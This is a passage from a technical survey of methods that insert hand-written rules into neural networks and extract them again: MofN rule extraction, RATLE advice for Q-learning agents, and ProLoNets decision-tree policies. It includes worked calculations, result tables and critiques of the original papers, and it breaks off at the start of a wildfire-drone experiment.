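1. Cluster the links by weight. Each link starts as its own cluster, and the method keeps merging the two closest until no pair is within 0.25. For Z, this gives a cluster of three links with weights near 6 (A, C and F) and a cluster of four with weights near 1.
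2. Average the weights within each cluster. The three large links now all have weight 6.1 and the four small ones 1.1.
3. Eliminate clusters that make no difference to whether the unit is on. The four small links go, for the reason given in the table below.
4. Optimise the biases. The first three steps may have changed when a unit switches on, so backpropagation retrains the biases while the weights stay fixed. The squashing function is at least five times as steep as before, which makes the units act almost like switches. Z needs no adjustment.
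5. Extract a weighted rule from what is left: Z if 6.1 × (number true among A, C and F) exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule by removing the weights. One true antecedent gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}".

| Large links on | Sum with no small links on | Sum with all four small links on | Z (bias 10.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
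| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

The small links never change the last column, so dropping them loses nothing, but the margin is small. With a bias of 10.4, one large link and all four small ones would turn Z on, and the arithmetic would no longer justify step 3. MofN would then use a looser test, which sets the cluster's contribution to zero for each training example in turn and deletes the cluster if Z's output never changes. The shortened rule works for the training examples but may fail on a new input that combines one large link with all four small ones.

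Often more than one cluster remains. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a rule with a threshold of 10, four antecedents (B, C, D, E) with weights of 5.1 each and three (X, Y, Z) with weights of 3.5 each. This rule simplifies to three rules: "2 of {B, C, D, E}", "1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}", and "X, Y and Z". If a rule would split into more than five rules, MofN leaves it in weighted form.

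The time MofN needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas a complete subset search takes exponential time.

### Two assumptions about the trained network

Both methods assume that units are nearly on or nearly off. If a unit's output is in between, its link contributes only part of its weight, and counting true antecedents gives the wrong sum. Suppose A and C in the example are hidden units with outputs of 0.7. A reader would count both as true and conclude that Z is on, but they contribute only 2 × 0.7 × 6.1, or about 8.5, which is too little to turn Z on.

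Towell and Shavlik report that the assumption held in the trained networks they inspected, though they give no figures. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added hidden units that did not come from the rules to the splice-junction network, each covering a stretch of up to 20 letters. The units built from rules almost always ended up on or off. The added units started with weights near zero and did so less reliably, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen their squashing functions during training to make rule extraction possible.

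The other assumption is that training does not change what a unit means. MofN needs this assumption to label each extracted rule with the unit's original name, such as "minus35". High fidelity is not evidence that these names are right, because shuffling the names of all the hidden units would not change the answers the rules compute.

Towell and Shavlik found that units' meanings were usually quite stable, but they cite an earlier warning by Sutton that this may not hold in general. A unit's meaning is likely to change when training adapts it to cover a missing rule, as described earlier. Towell and Shavlik recommend that a system at least flag the affected rules for review, which MofN does not do. For a unit directly above the inputs, a reader can compare the new antecedents with the old ones. For units higher in the network, this comparison is only as reliable as the labels of the units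 below them.

Added hidden units have no original names to reuse, so Towell and colleagues named each after the stretch of DNA it covered. These names identify a unit's inputs but not the pattern it detects. One such unit detected C, A and G in the last three places before a border. To see whether these rules were accidents of a single training run, the researchers compared them across the ten networks of a cross-validation. Of 20 antecedents in a typical set, 14 recurred in at least six of the other nine networks. We should expect some of this consistency, because any two of the training sets shared most of their examples.

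Neither assumption holds well for an ordinary network. Its units have no names, and its concepts are often spread over many units. Nothing makes its weights form clusters either, and Towell found that MofN did not produce small, accurate rule sets from such networks. Craven tried to make the weights cluster by adding a training penalty that draws each unit's weights towards a few shared values. On test examples from the promoter task, the extracted rules were 88.9% accurate and the networks 92.1%, and the two agreed on 89.3%. The results were essentially the same without the penalty, so the penalty does not explain why extraction worked there. Clustering the weights also does not make a hidden unit stand for a concept that a person would recognise.

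### Accuracy and size of the extracted rules

Towell and Shavlik compared the methods using ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on new examples than those from SUBSET and EITHER. They also beat C4.5, a decision-tree method that had no initial rules. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the networks'. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the networks were statistically indistinguishable, so inserting rules and extracting them again gave no clear gain in accuracy over learning a tree from the examples alone.

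SUBSET, which produced the 322 promoter rules mentioned earlier, produced 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the initial sets contained and about as many antecedents, counted before simplification. In the promoter set that Towell and Shavlik printed, 14 initial rules became nine. Individual MofN rules were somewhat longer than SUBSET's and contained more negated conditions, but there were so many fewer of them that the whole set was easier to understand.

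On splice junctions, the extracted rules made slightly fewer test errors than the networks. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training examples. Many of these patterns are stored in weak links, which MofN deletes. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting on promoters, the networks improved and the rules lost the advantage they had shown in earlier tests.

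Towell and Shavlik tested the explanation further on the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks whose correct rules are known. One task is to recognise cases that have exactly two of six properties, which takes 15 ordinary rules of six antecedents each, or a single rule with two M-of-N conditions. They damaged the correct rules, built networks from them and trained the networks on increasing numbers of the 432 possible cases. In all but one of the variants they plotted, the extracted rules classified every case correctly with fewer training examples than the network needed. But extraction could not make up for a network's failure to learn, and in seven of the 15 damaged versions of the "exactly two" task, the network could not even fit its training examples.

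### Agreement where the network is wrong

If the extracted rules are to replace the network, it is welcome that they avoid some of its mistakes. It is a problem for someone who reads the rules to find out what is wrong with a network that stays in use. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples and reported it separately for those that the network classified correctly and incorrectly:

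| Problem | Method | Overall agreement | Agreement when network is right | Agreement when network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |

(The 99% is slightly too high for the other figures in its row, since an overall rate cannot exceed both of its parts. Averaging over many networks may account for this.)

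The promoter rules repeat the network's mistake on only one in ten of the training sequences it misclassifies. Because there are only two classes, the rules classify the rest correctly, so a biologist who reads the rules to learn where the network goes wrong would miss those errors.

The rules also make mistakes that the network does not. The splice-junction figures imply that the network misclassified about 30 of every 1,000 training examples. The rules repeat nine or ten of these errors. They also disagree with the network on 5% of the 970 or so examples it gets right, which adds about 48 errors, roughly five times as many as they repeat.

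MofN drops weak links and retrains the biases, and both steps probably contribute to this. Towell and Shavlik trace most differences between the rules and the network to the combined effect of the dropped links, and the MONKS results suggest that these links also cause many of the network's errors. Step 4 retrains the biases on the training examples, which pulls the rules towards the correct answers rather than the network's answers. SUBSET does neither and reproduces more of the network's errors, but its rules match the rest of the network's behaviour less closely.

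A high overall figure can hide all this, because most of the agreement comes from easy cases. Any two classifiers that are right on 97% and 95% of the same examples must agree on at least 92% of them, even if they work in different ways. The figures for wrong answers are more informative but less certain, because the networks made few errors on their training examples. Towell and Shavlik did not publish the same breakdown for new examples, where it would matter most. A better way to look for faults would be to run the rules and the network on the same examples and examine the cases where they differ.

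Testing on examples also does not establish whether a rule holds for every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding this is co-NP-complete, for M-of-N rules as well as simpler ones. The proof covers networks of step units and of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no known method can confirm one quickly for every network, though checking small networks may still be feasible.

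### The refined promoter rules and biology

Fidelity measures how closely the extracted rules match the network. Towell and Shavlik also extracted rules from a network trained on all 106 sequences and compared them with what biologists knew about promoters.

The largest change was the loss of the conformation rules, which left only the two contact patterns. Like MofN, EITHER dropped these rules, and a method that could use them as extra inputs seldom did. Towell and Shavlik took the deletion as evidence that the letters outside the two contact regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis implies.

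Within the contact regions, the extracted rules largely confirmed the letters that the biologists had listed. One of the initial patterns for the −35 region, TTG-CA (the dash stands for any letter), was unchanged. Another, CTTGAC, had required all six letters, but the most similar new rule requires any three out of five of those letters. The looser requirement makes biological sense because the initial patterns were "consensus sequences", which list the most common letter at each position, and no letter occurs in every promoter. RNA polymerase also attaches through several chemical bonds, and may be able to attach with only some of them.

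The extracted rules added information about which substitutions count against a promoter. One rule for the −10 region requires at least two of three letters, C, A and T, each at a particular position. It also excludes any sequence with A or G in place of the C, any other letter in place of the A, or C or G in place of the T. With some effort, a reader can work out that the A is compulsory and that at least one of the other two letters must accompany it. Towell and Shavlik single out the third of these positions, where a T is strong evidence for a promoter but a C or G rules the pattern out.

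The C in the same rule is harder to explain. One of the initial patterns has a T at that position, and according to the biological literature, about 85% of promoters have a T there. The new rule may cover some of the exceptions, or it may reflect chance among only 53 promoters, and the rule alone is not enough to tell which.

Five of the eight pattern rules stayed in weighted form, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the set somewhat murky. One rule for the −35 region has a threshold of 10. A sequence scores 4 points for each match with TTGAT and 1.5 for each of three other letters, and loses 1.5 for each of five unfavourable ones. Three matches score 12, which passes the threshold. Two unfavourable letters reduce the score to 9, which fails, but one of the three extra letters can raise it to 10.5, which passes. A person can calculate the score for a given sequence but would struggle to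 describe the rule's pattern in words.

This format may be familiar to biologists. They already used weight matrices, which are tables that assign a score to each letter at each position, and added up the scores to judge a sequence. Towell and Shavlik note that their rules can be rewritten in nearly the same form, but they compared only the formats and did not check their numbers against a published matrix.

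The exact thresholds also deserve little weight. Besides relaxing all the patterns equally, Ortega tried all 388,800 ways of setting how many letters each contact pattern must match. Twelve of them classified 103 of the 106 sequences correctly, and 5,148 were right on at least 93.4%. The data support the general finding that the patterns tolerate mismatches, but thousands of combinations of thresholds fit almost equally well, so a biologist has little reason to prefer the ones a particular network learned.

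## RATLE: rules given as advice to an agent while it learns

KBANN takes all its rules before training starts, so the person writing them has not yet seen the network make a mistake. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, let a person add rules during training. The person watches an agent learning a simple video game, notices something it does badly, and writes a few lines of advice in a small programming language. A compiler turns the advice into new units in the agent's network, and the agent continues learning. Maclin calls the system RATLE in his 1995 doctoral thesis.

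RATLE uses a Q-network, which takes a description of the current state as input and has one output for each action, the estimated return Q(s, a). Q-learning has no separate policy, so advice about what to do has to be encoded in the network as information about how much an action is worth.

Advice about a game also tends to involve sequences, such as "go east, then north", which KBANN's rules cannot express. Maclin's earlier system, FSKBANN, handles sequences with rules organised around finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. FSKBANN maps these automata into a recurrent network, which receives some of its own earlier results as inputs. Maclin used it to refine the Chou-Fasman algorithm, a hand-written method for predicting the local folding of proteins, and the refined version outperformed both the original and an ordinary network. RATLE represents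 plans in a similar way to FSKBANN.

### From a line of advice to units

The game takes place on a grid of 7 by 7 squares, where the agent collects reward objects, avoids enemies and can destroy them. It can move or push in any of four directions, or do nothing, which makes nine actions. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture on the 1994 paper, gives this piece of advice as a sample:

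```
IF   An Enemy IS (Near AND West) AND
     An Obstacle IS (Near AND North)
THEN MULTIACTION
        MoveEast
        MoveNorth
     END
```

The agent's surroundings are divided into sectors, and each input gives the percentage of one sector that one type of object occupies. No input directly represents "near" or "west", so someone must define the vocabulary in terms of these inputs before anyone can give advice. RATLE then translates the advice as follows.

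1. **Conditions.** The compiler adds a hidden unit, A, that is on when an enemy is near in the west and an obstacle is near in the north. This is an "and" of two conditions, so with KBANN's usual settings the weights would be 4 and 4 and the bias 6.
2. **First action.** A link with a positive weight runs from A to the output for MoveEast. When A is on, the estimated value of moving east goes up.
3. **Memory.** A also switches on a unit called State 1. At the next time step, the value of State 1 returns to the network as an additional input, so the network has a record that the plan has begun.
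4. **Second action.** Another hidden unit, B, is on when that record is on and the agent's previous action was MoveEast. B raises the estimated value of MoveNorth.

The previous action matters in step 4 because the agent may not have taken the advice. If it did something else, B stays off and the plan lapses.

A loop works like the two-step plan above but needs a second way to start. In another sample, an agent that is surrounded, can push east and has an enemy nearby should push east and then move east, repeating both actions until it can no longer push east or is no longer surrounded. A round starts either when the opening condition is true or when the agent has just completed a round and the stopping condition is still false. The enemy is part of only the opening condition, so the loop can continue after the enemy has gone.

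RATLE adds all of these units beside the agent's existing hidden units. The resulting network may be mostly learned from the agent's own experience, with a few units added from advice, whereas KBANN's rules determine the shape of the whole network.

### A higher estimate, not a command

Suppose an enemy is near in the west and an obstacle in the north. Before the advice, the network estimated the value of moving east at 0.4 and of moving south, the best option, at 0.6. The link from unit A adds 0.5 to the estimate for moving east, raising it to 0.9, so the agent moves east. If the estimate for moving south had been 1.0, the agent would still have moved south.

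After each move, Q-learning adjusts the estimate towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is the discount on later rewards and α is the learning rate. If moving east is actually worth only 0.2 and α is 0.1, its estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.83 after one visit, 0.61 after five and 0.57 after six. South then has the higher estimate again, so experience has overridden the advice.

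The correction then mostly stops, because the agent no longer moves east in this situation except when it explores. If all of the change fell on the link from A, that link would still add 0.17 to the value of moving east. Anyone inspecting the link would see what looks like a working rule in favour of moving east, even though the network moves south.

Putting a rule into a value estimate also has a side effect on other states, because the formula trains each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. With γ at 0.9, raising the best estimate in this state from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.27 to the target for any action that leads to it. Until experience corrects the estimate, the agent may favour moves towards squares next to an enemy because somebody gave it advice for that situation. A rule placed directly in a policy does not change the value estimates in this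 way.

RATLE only partly meets the definition of editability. New advice takes effect at once and without retraining, but it changes the policy in the stated way only where the added value is large enough to determine which action is chosen, and only as long as training keeps it that large. Old advice is harder to edit. A thousand episodes later, the line that the person wrote corresponds to no particular part of the network, and deleting the units added for it would not restore the earlier policy, because the other weights have adapted to them. The practical remedy is to give further advice that counteracts the first.

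### Results in the game

In the main experiment, Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 episodes, inserted one of four sets of advice, and then trained the agents for another 2,000 episodes. The baseline agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. According to *Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), a student's review of the paper, each episode used a randomly generated layout and ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps. The table combines the two sets of averages that Nandivada reports.

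| Advice | Total reward | Enemies destroyed | Reward objects collected | Survival time (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every set of advice raised the total reward by between 30% and 52%, and the gains were significant at the 99% level. The other columns show that the advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number destroyed, and the advice on being surrounded gave the longest survival. The advised agents' extra units would hardly explain why each set of advice improved the outcome it was meant to improve, although a larger network might do better overall simply because of its size.

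The agents still played poorly. Even those that survived longest lasted less than a tenth of the 500 steps allowed, and those that destroyed the most enemies averaged fewer than one every two episodes. Gustafson calls the improvements minor. He also doubts that advice achieves the method's purpose of reducing the training an agent needs, because the units and links it adds bring new weights to train. The averages in the table can't settle this, because they compare agents after the same number of episodes. Testing it would require counting how many episodes an advised agent takes to reach the baseline's 1.32.

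In a second experiment, agents received the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and all converged to about the same reward. A person can therefore watch an agent before advising it and lose little reward in the long run. This is useful because it is much easier to say what an agent is doing wrong than to foresee it.

Both experiments gave each agent advice only once. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, then tested repeated advice and found that later pieces could bring further gains. They also found that RATLE outperformed a naive technique for using advice. In Maclin's thesis, on two simulated test problems, each with several agents, the RATLE agent outperformed both an agent without advice and one that received instruction but did not refine it. The second result suggests that the teachers' advice was useful but imperfect, and that training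 improved on it.

### Bad advice, and what became of the good

Neither of the 1994 experiments tested deliberately bad advice. Maclin and Shavlik relied on Q-learning to "wash out" poor advice, as Nandivada puts it, and the significant gains they announced in 1996 were for an agent "given good advice". The worked example suggests that Q-learning could plausibly wash out bad advice, but the agent in that example made the bad move six times before it stopped. In a video game this loses a few points. Where a single mistake could do serious harm, a person would want to catch the bad advice before the agent acts on it.

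Errors in the other direction can last longer. If advice makes a mediocre action look slightly better than a good one, and the mediocre action then earns about what the network predicts, training does not lower the estimate. The agent discovers the better action only through exploration. KBANN's training examples are fixed, so they include the cases that contradict a wrong rule, whereas an advised agent's data depend partly on the advice.

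There is little evidence that anyone extracted the refined advice from a RATLE network. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's summary of Maclin's thesis describes only inserting and refining advice.

MofN would be hard to apply to a Q-network because it works on one unit at a time, while the choice of action depends on comparing all the outputs. A rule for moving east has to guarantee that the MoveEast output exceeds each of the other eight, and all nine are sums of contributions from the advice units and the older hidden units. Multi-step plans add to the difficulty because the same sensor readings can lead to different actions, depending on the state units.

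Craven's thesis instead uses TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained model and builds a decision tree from its outputs, without examining its weights. He applied it to various networks, including some from reinforcement learning. Such a tree could describe an advised agent's overall behavior, but it would not match the original advice line by line, so the person who wrote a rule would still have to work out whether the agent had kept it.

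### Later advice-taking at Wisconsin

The group later moved away from inserting units. *Knowledge-Based Support-Vector Regression for Reinforcement Learning* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2005) used linear models, partly because they are easier to understand. These models compute each action's value as a weighted sum of the state's features, plus a constant.

A rule in this setting is a constraint on the values. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, use rules that prefer one action to another:

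if Bx ≤ d, then Q_p(x) − Q_n(x) ≥ β

The first part is a set of conditions on the features x. The second requires the value of the preferred action p to exceed that of the other action n by at least β. For example, an adviser might want a simulated footballer to prefer passing (p) to holding the ball (n) when the nearest opponent is at most 10 metres away. This comes closer than RATLE to what an adviser usually means, because it concerns the choice between two actions rather than the value of one.

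The learner finds the weights by minimising

model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit

Model size is the sum of the absolute weights, and the two misfit terms measure how far the values depart from the agent's experience and from the rules. C and μ set the penalty for each kind of departure. The agent can therefore follow a rule, follow it approximately or ignore it. Torrey and colleagues reduce μ over time, so that advice has less influence as experience accumulates. In RATLE, the influence of advice fades only if training changes the weights.

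The newer method also keeps the written rule separate from the learned weights. The agent solves the problem from scratch after every 25 episodes, so a person could change or delete a rule and the next solution would reflect it. The adviser could also calculate the advice misfit for each rule to see how badly the current values violate it, which a RATLE user could not learn from the network. A changed rule would still be weighed against the data, so it would be no more binding than the original.

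Advice also no longer had to come from people. Torrey and colleagues had an agent analyse its experience in one simulated soccer task, learn rules for when an action succeeds, and pass them on as advice for another task. A person specified how the two tasks corresponded and could add hints such as "shoot when close to the goal". This substantially sped up learning. The procedure resembles the cycle of extraction and reinsertion, but the rules come from records of play rather than the weights of a trained network.

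Other projects changed who could give advice and what tasks it covered. Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik (2002), in *A System for Building Intelligent Agents*, kept the older approach, compiling users' instructions into neural networks for agents that search the web. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, working with Shavlik, set out to translate advice in ordinary English into a formal representation for soccer players. Work on refining the rules themselves also resumed, and Maclin's list of *Recent Publications* includes papers on it from 2007 and 2011, both for support-vector learners.

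## ProLoNets: a person's decision tree as the starting policy

RATLE can only raise the estimated value of the action that a rule recommends, so the agent may still choose another. ProLoNets (Propositional Logic Nets) put the rules in the policy itself. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2021) turn a person's decision tree into a network that gives a probability for each action. The network can act immediately, and reinforcement learning then improves it. The person doesn't have to demonstrate the task or label actions as good or bad. The method requires inputs that people can name, such as a position or a number of soldiers, and a fixed list of actions.

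### From a tree to a network

Each test in the tree becomes a unit with the output

D = σ[α(w·x − c)]

Here x is the list of numbers describing the state, w holds one weight for each input, c is the threshold and σ is the logistic function. For the gardener's test "hotter than 28 °C", the weight on temperature is 1, the other weights are 0 and c is 28. The test passes to degree D and fails to degree 1 − D. A large α makes the test almost all-or-nothing, while an α of 0 makes every test return 0.5. Silva and Gombolay start α at 1 and let training change it.

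Each leaf becomes a list of weights, one per action, with 1 for the action the person chose and 0 for the rest. To find how much a leaf counts, the network multiplies the test outputs along the path to it, using D for each "yes" and 1 − D for each "no". It then adds up the leaves' weights in these proportions. For the gardener's tree at 27 °C and 82% humidity, with α = 1, the calculation is:

| Path to the leaf | Share | Action |
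|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.27 | open |
| not hot, not warm | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | shut |
| not hot, warm, damp | 0.73 × 1.00 × 0.88 = 0.64 | open |
| not hot, warm, not damp | 0.73 × 1.00 × 0.12 = 0.09 | shut |

The network's scores are 0.91 for opening the vent and 0.09 for shutting it. The written rules also open the vent in this hour, but only because it is warm and damp. In the network, the "hot" leaf supplies over a quarter of the total even though 27 °C is not hot. A tree in which every leaf contributes is called a soft tree.

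KBANN's inputs were true or false, so someone had to choose the 28 °C threshold before the data reached the network. A ProLoNet takes the temperature as a number, so training can move the threshold to 26 °C if that works better.

### How closely the starting policy follows the rules

Silva and Gombolay illustrate the method with cart pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. Suppose a person says to move left if the cart is right of centre, and otherwise to move right. This rule becomes a single test with weights [1, 0, 0, 0] and threshold 0, and two leaves, [1, 0] for left and [0, 1] for right.

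In the state [2, 1, 0, 3], the test returns σ(2), or 0.88, and the output is

0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12]

The worked example uses these numbers as probabilities, so the agent moves left 88% of the time. But the paper's general description adds a final softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. This turns 0.88 into 0.68, so the agent breaks the rule about one time in three instead of one in eight. The algorithm in the paper's appendix has no softmax, but an earlier code release by Silva does.

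With the softmax, even complete certainty does not make the network obey the rule. If every test is exactly 0 or 1, the chosen action has a score of 1 and the others have 0. Among n actions, the chosen one then has a probability of e / (e + n − 1):

| Task | Actions | Highest starting probability of the rule's action |
|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 2 | 0.73 |
| Lunar lander, wildfire tracking | 4 | 0.48 |
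| StarCraft II minigame | 10 | 0.23 |
| StarCraft II full game | 44 | 0.06 |

In Silva's earlier code, the StarCraft agents choose only among the three most probable actions, which raises the last two figures to 0.58. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it would not affect an agent that always took the most probable action. But these agents pick at random according to the probabilities, so the rule makes an action more likely without guaranteeing it.

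The same rule from a person can also produce very different starting policies depending on the units of measurement. The cart-pole simulator reports the pole's angle in radians and ends the episode when the pole leans by more than about 0.21, or 12 degrees. With a weight of 1, the test "is the pole leaning right?" therefore never returns more than σ(0.21), or 0.55, which is close to an even chance. If the simulator used degrees, the same test would return more than 0.99 at the same angle.

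Some of this looseness is deliberate, because a less confident tree explores more actions. It still weakens the claim that the agent can follow an expert's strategy immediately. On cart pole, the longest run that Silva and Gombolay saw from an untrained ProLoNet was about 80 steps, and the task counts as solved at 500. The rules themselves may have been partly responsible. Raising the leaf weights from 1 to 5 would make the agent follow the rules more closely, increasing the 0.68 in the example to 0.98.

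### What training changes

Silva and Gombolay describe updating the policy after each episode with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. The updates can change every weight, threshold and leaf, as well as α. The critic starts as a copy of the policy network because the person was not asked to estimate returns. Its first value estimates are therefore the 0s and 1s meant for choosing actions, which provide little information about expected reward.

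Training soon makes each test depend on inputs that the person never mentioned. The slope of a test's output with respect to its weights is αD(1 − D)x. In the cart-pole state above, that is 0.105 × [2, 1, 0, 3], or about [0.21, 0.11, 0, 0.32]. The person's rule refers only to the cart's position, yet the slope is largest for the weight on the pole's velocity. The optimiser rescales the steps for individual weights, but nothing keeps the zero weights at zero. KBANN's zero-weight links could also change during training.

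A tree with few tests may be too small to represent a better policy. KBANN users had to guess how many units to add, but a ProLoNet can add tests during training, which Silva and Gombolay call dynamic growth. The agent keeps a second, deeper copy of its policy that replaces each leaf with a random test and two random leaves. It acts with the shallower copy and trains both.

The decision to grow depends on entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly a leaf spreads its weight over the actions. It is 0 if one action has all the weight and 0.69 if two actions share it equally. The deeper copy's test and two leaves replace a leaf when

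H(old leaf) > H(new leaf 1) + H(new leaf 2) + ε

Silva and Gombolay's network grows when the old leaf's entropy exceeds the combined entropy of the two new leaves by more than a margin ε, which they set to 0.1. In their cart-pole example, training has left the old leaf at [0.5, 0.5], which gives no guidance, while the new leaves are [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. They say the network grows in this case, but it would do so only without the margin. The old leaf's entropy is 0.693, and the new leaves' entropies add up to 0.650, or 0.750 with the margin. New leaves of [0.92, 0.08] and [0.08, 0.92] would meet the condition, since their total with the margin is 0.658.

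The criterion measures how decisive the new leaves are, not whether the new branch earns more reward. Two new leaves that both strongly favour moving left would pass, although the test above them would then have almost no effect on the action. In Silva's earlier code, each new test also starts with a random weight on every input, so a test added to a cart-pole tree might be whether 0.2 × position − 0.1 × velocity + 0.3 × angle − 0.2 × pole velocity exceeds 0.1, an unnamed condition that no person wrote.

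### Results with the researchers' own rules

One of the two researchers wrote the rules for the main experiments. In lunar lander, the agent fires engines to land a small craft gently. The rules keep the craft level while it is high up and limit its vertical speed near the ground. After seeing agents land successfully but keep firing their side engines, the researchers added tests for whether both legs were down. Trees with and without these tests performed about equally well.

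In the StarCraft II minigame, the agent controls three units on a map that it can only partly see. It gains a point for each enemy killed and loses a point for each of its own units killed. The rules make the units stay together, attack whatever is nearest and otherwise sweep around the edge of the map.

Silva and Gombolay then removed parts of the method or damaged the rules. They damaged the rules by randomly reversing the signs of some test weights, thresholds and leaves. A reversed leaf discourages the action that the person recommended. The table gives reward in thousands, apparently summed over all of training, since a single cart-pole episode can earn at most 500.

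| Version | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Minigame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and growth | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Rules, no growth | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| Random starting values | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |
| 5% reversed | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| 10% reversed | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
| 15% reversed | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |

Neither the random nor the damaged networks grow in Silva's earlier code, so they should be compared with the second row. In the minigame, nearly all of the reward comes from the rules rather than from growth. In lunar lander, by contrast, a network with rules alone did no better than one with random starting values, and the improvement came with growth, though the margins of error are wide. Cart pole is so easy that even a randomly initialised tree with a single test solved it.

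The effect of damaging the rules differed between the same groups of tasks. On cart pole and lunar lander, reversing parts of the rules made little difference because the rules had contributed little. In the minigame, reversing 5% reduced the reward by about 40%, even though this changed the sign of less than one test's weights on average, since the tree had at most about ten tests. Training did not make up for the damage, but even the most heavily damaged rules did far better than random values. This is consistent with KBANN's tolerance of a moderate share of inverted antecedents.

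Small differences in how the rules were written also mattered in the minigame. Units following one seven-test tree drifted apart and died quickly. A 15-test tree made them spend too much time walking instead of shooting, and the enemy overran them.

The full game of StarCraft II is much harder, with 193 inputs and 44 actions, each a high-level order such as "build a pylon". The rules first cover urgent needs such as defence and idle workers, then follow a build order until the army is large enough to attack. The agent played against the game's built-in opponent and moved up a difficulty level once it was winning more than 80% of its games.

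| Built-in opponent | ProLoNet before training | ProLoNet after training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

After 5,000 episodes, no other agent had won a game. This is the strongest evidence for starting from rules. An agent that wins one game in ten has some successes to learn from, but random play in a long game with 44 possible orders may never produce a win. The researchers also reversed any update that didn't raise the agent's chance of winning, which probably helped preserve what the rules supplied. They found that trees with too many parameters often deteriorated quickly, presumably because small changes to many parameters add up, and that smaller trees stayed closer to the starting policy while still improving.

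### Copying the rules' answers or only their shape

The same rules can also serve as a teacher. LOKI, a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018, has an ordinary network imitate a teacher for a set number of episodes and then switches to reinforcement learning. Silva and Gombolay used their hand-written rules as the teacher, for 200 episodes on cart pole and up to 1,000 in the full StarCraft game. Imitation puts no restrictions on the network's architecture, but the network learns only what the rules recommend in the states it visits, and no unit stands for a particular rule. LOKI matched the rules it had imitated in the minigame but never improved on them, and it did not win any matches in the full game.

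DJINN (deep jointly-informed neural networks), by contrast, uses a decision tree's shape but has to learn the tests itself. Humbird, Peterson and McClarren designed it to learn a tree from labelled data and then use the tree's shape to set the number of layers and the links between them. Silva and Gombolay adapted DJINN to accept a hand-written tree, and it too won no full games. A ProLoNet with random starting values is a cleaner test of structure without rules, because it differs from the full method only in lacking the rules and growth. It scored −1.3 in the minigame, which agrees with KBANN's earlier results on promoters.

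The comparison with LOKI may be less fair than it looks. Silva and Gombolay state that LOKI's teacher and the ProLoNet use the same rules, but several thresholds differ in Silva's earlier code. In the full game, the teacher's first test checks for more than 12 attacking units, while the ProLoNet's checks for more than eight. The teacher orders new workers when it has fewer than 15, and the ProLoNet does so when it has fewer than 20. In lunar lander, one test checks for a vertical velocity below 0.2 in the teacher and below −0.2 in the ProLoNet. If the published experiments kept these differences, some of LOKI's disadvantage could come from its teacher's worse rules.

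The full-game results also include an odd comparison with the hand-written rules, run without any network. Taken literally, the zeros in the last column mean that the rules won no games, while the untrained network built from them won up to 14%. Different thresholds could explain this, or the network's random choices could have got it out of situations where the rules were stuck. Either way, someone reading the rules would not have known how the network would play, even before training.

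### Fifteen people write the rules

Silva and Gombolay also tested whether people without special training could supply useful rules. In their simulation, two drones track two spreading wildfires on a 500 by 500 grid. The drones cannot communicate. Each one observes how far north and west it is of each fire, and whether it is closer to that fire than the other drone is. It can move in four directions, and its reward is the negative of its distance from the fires, so the best possible score is zero.

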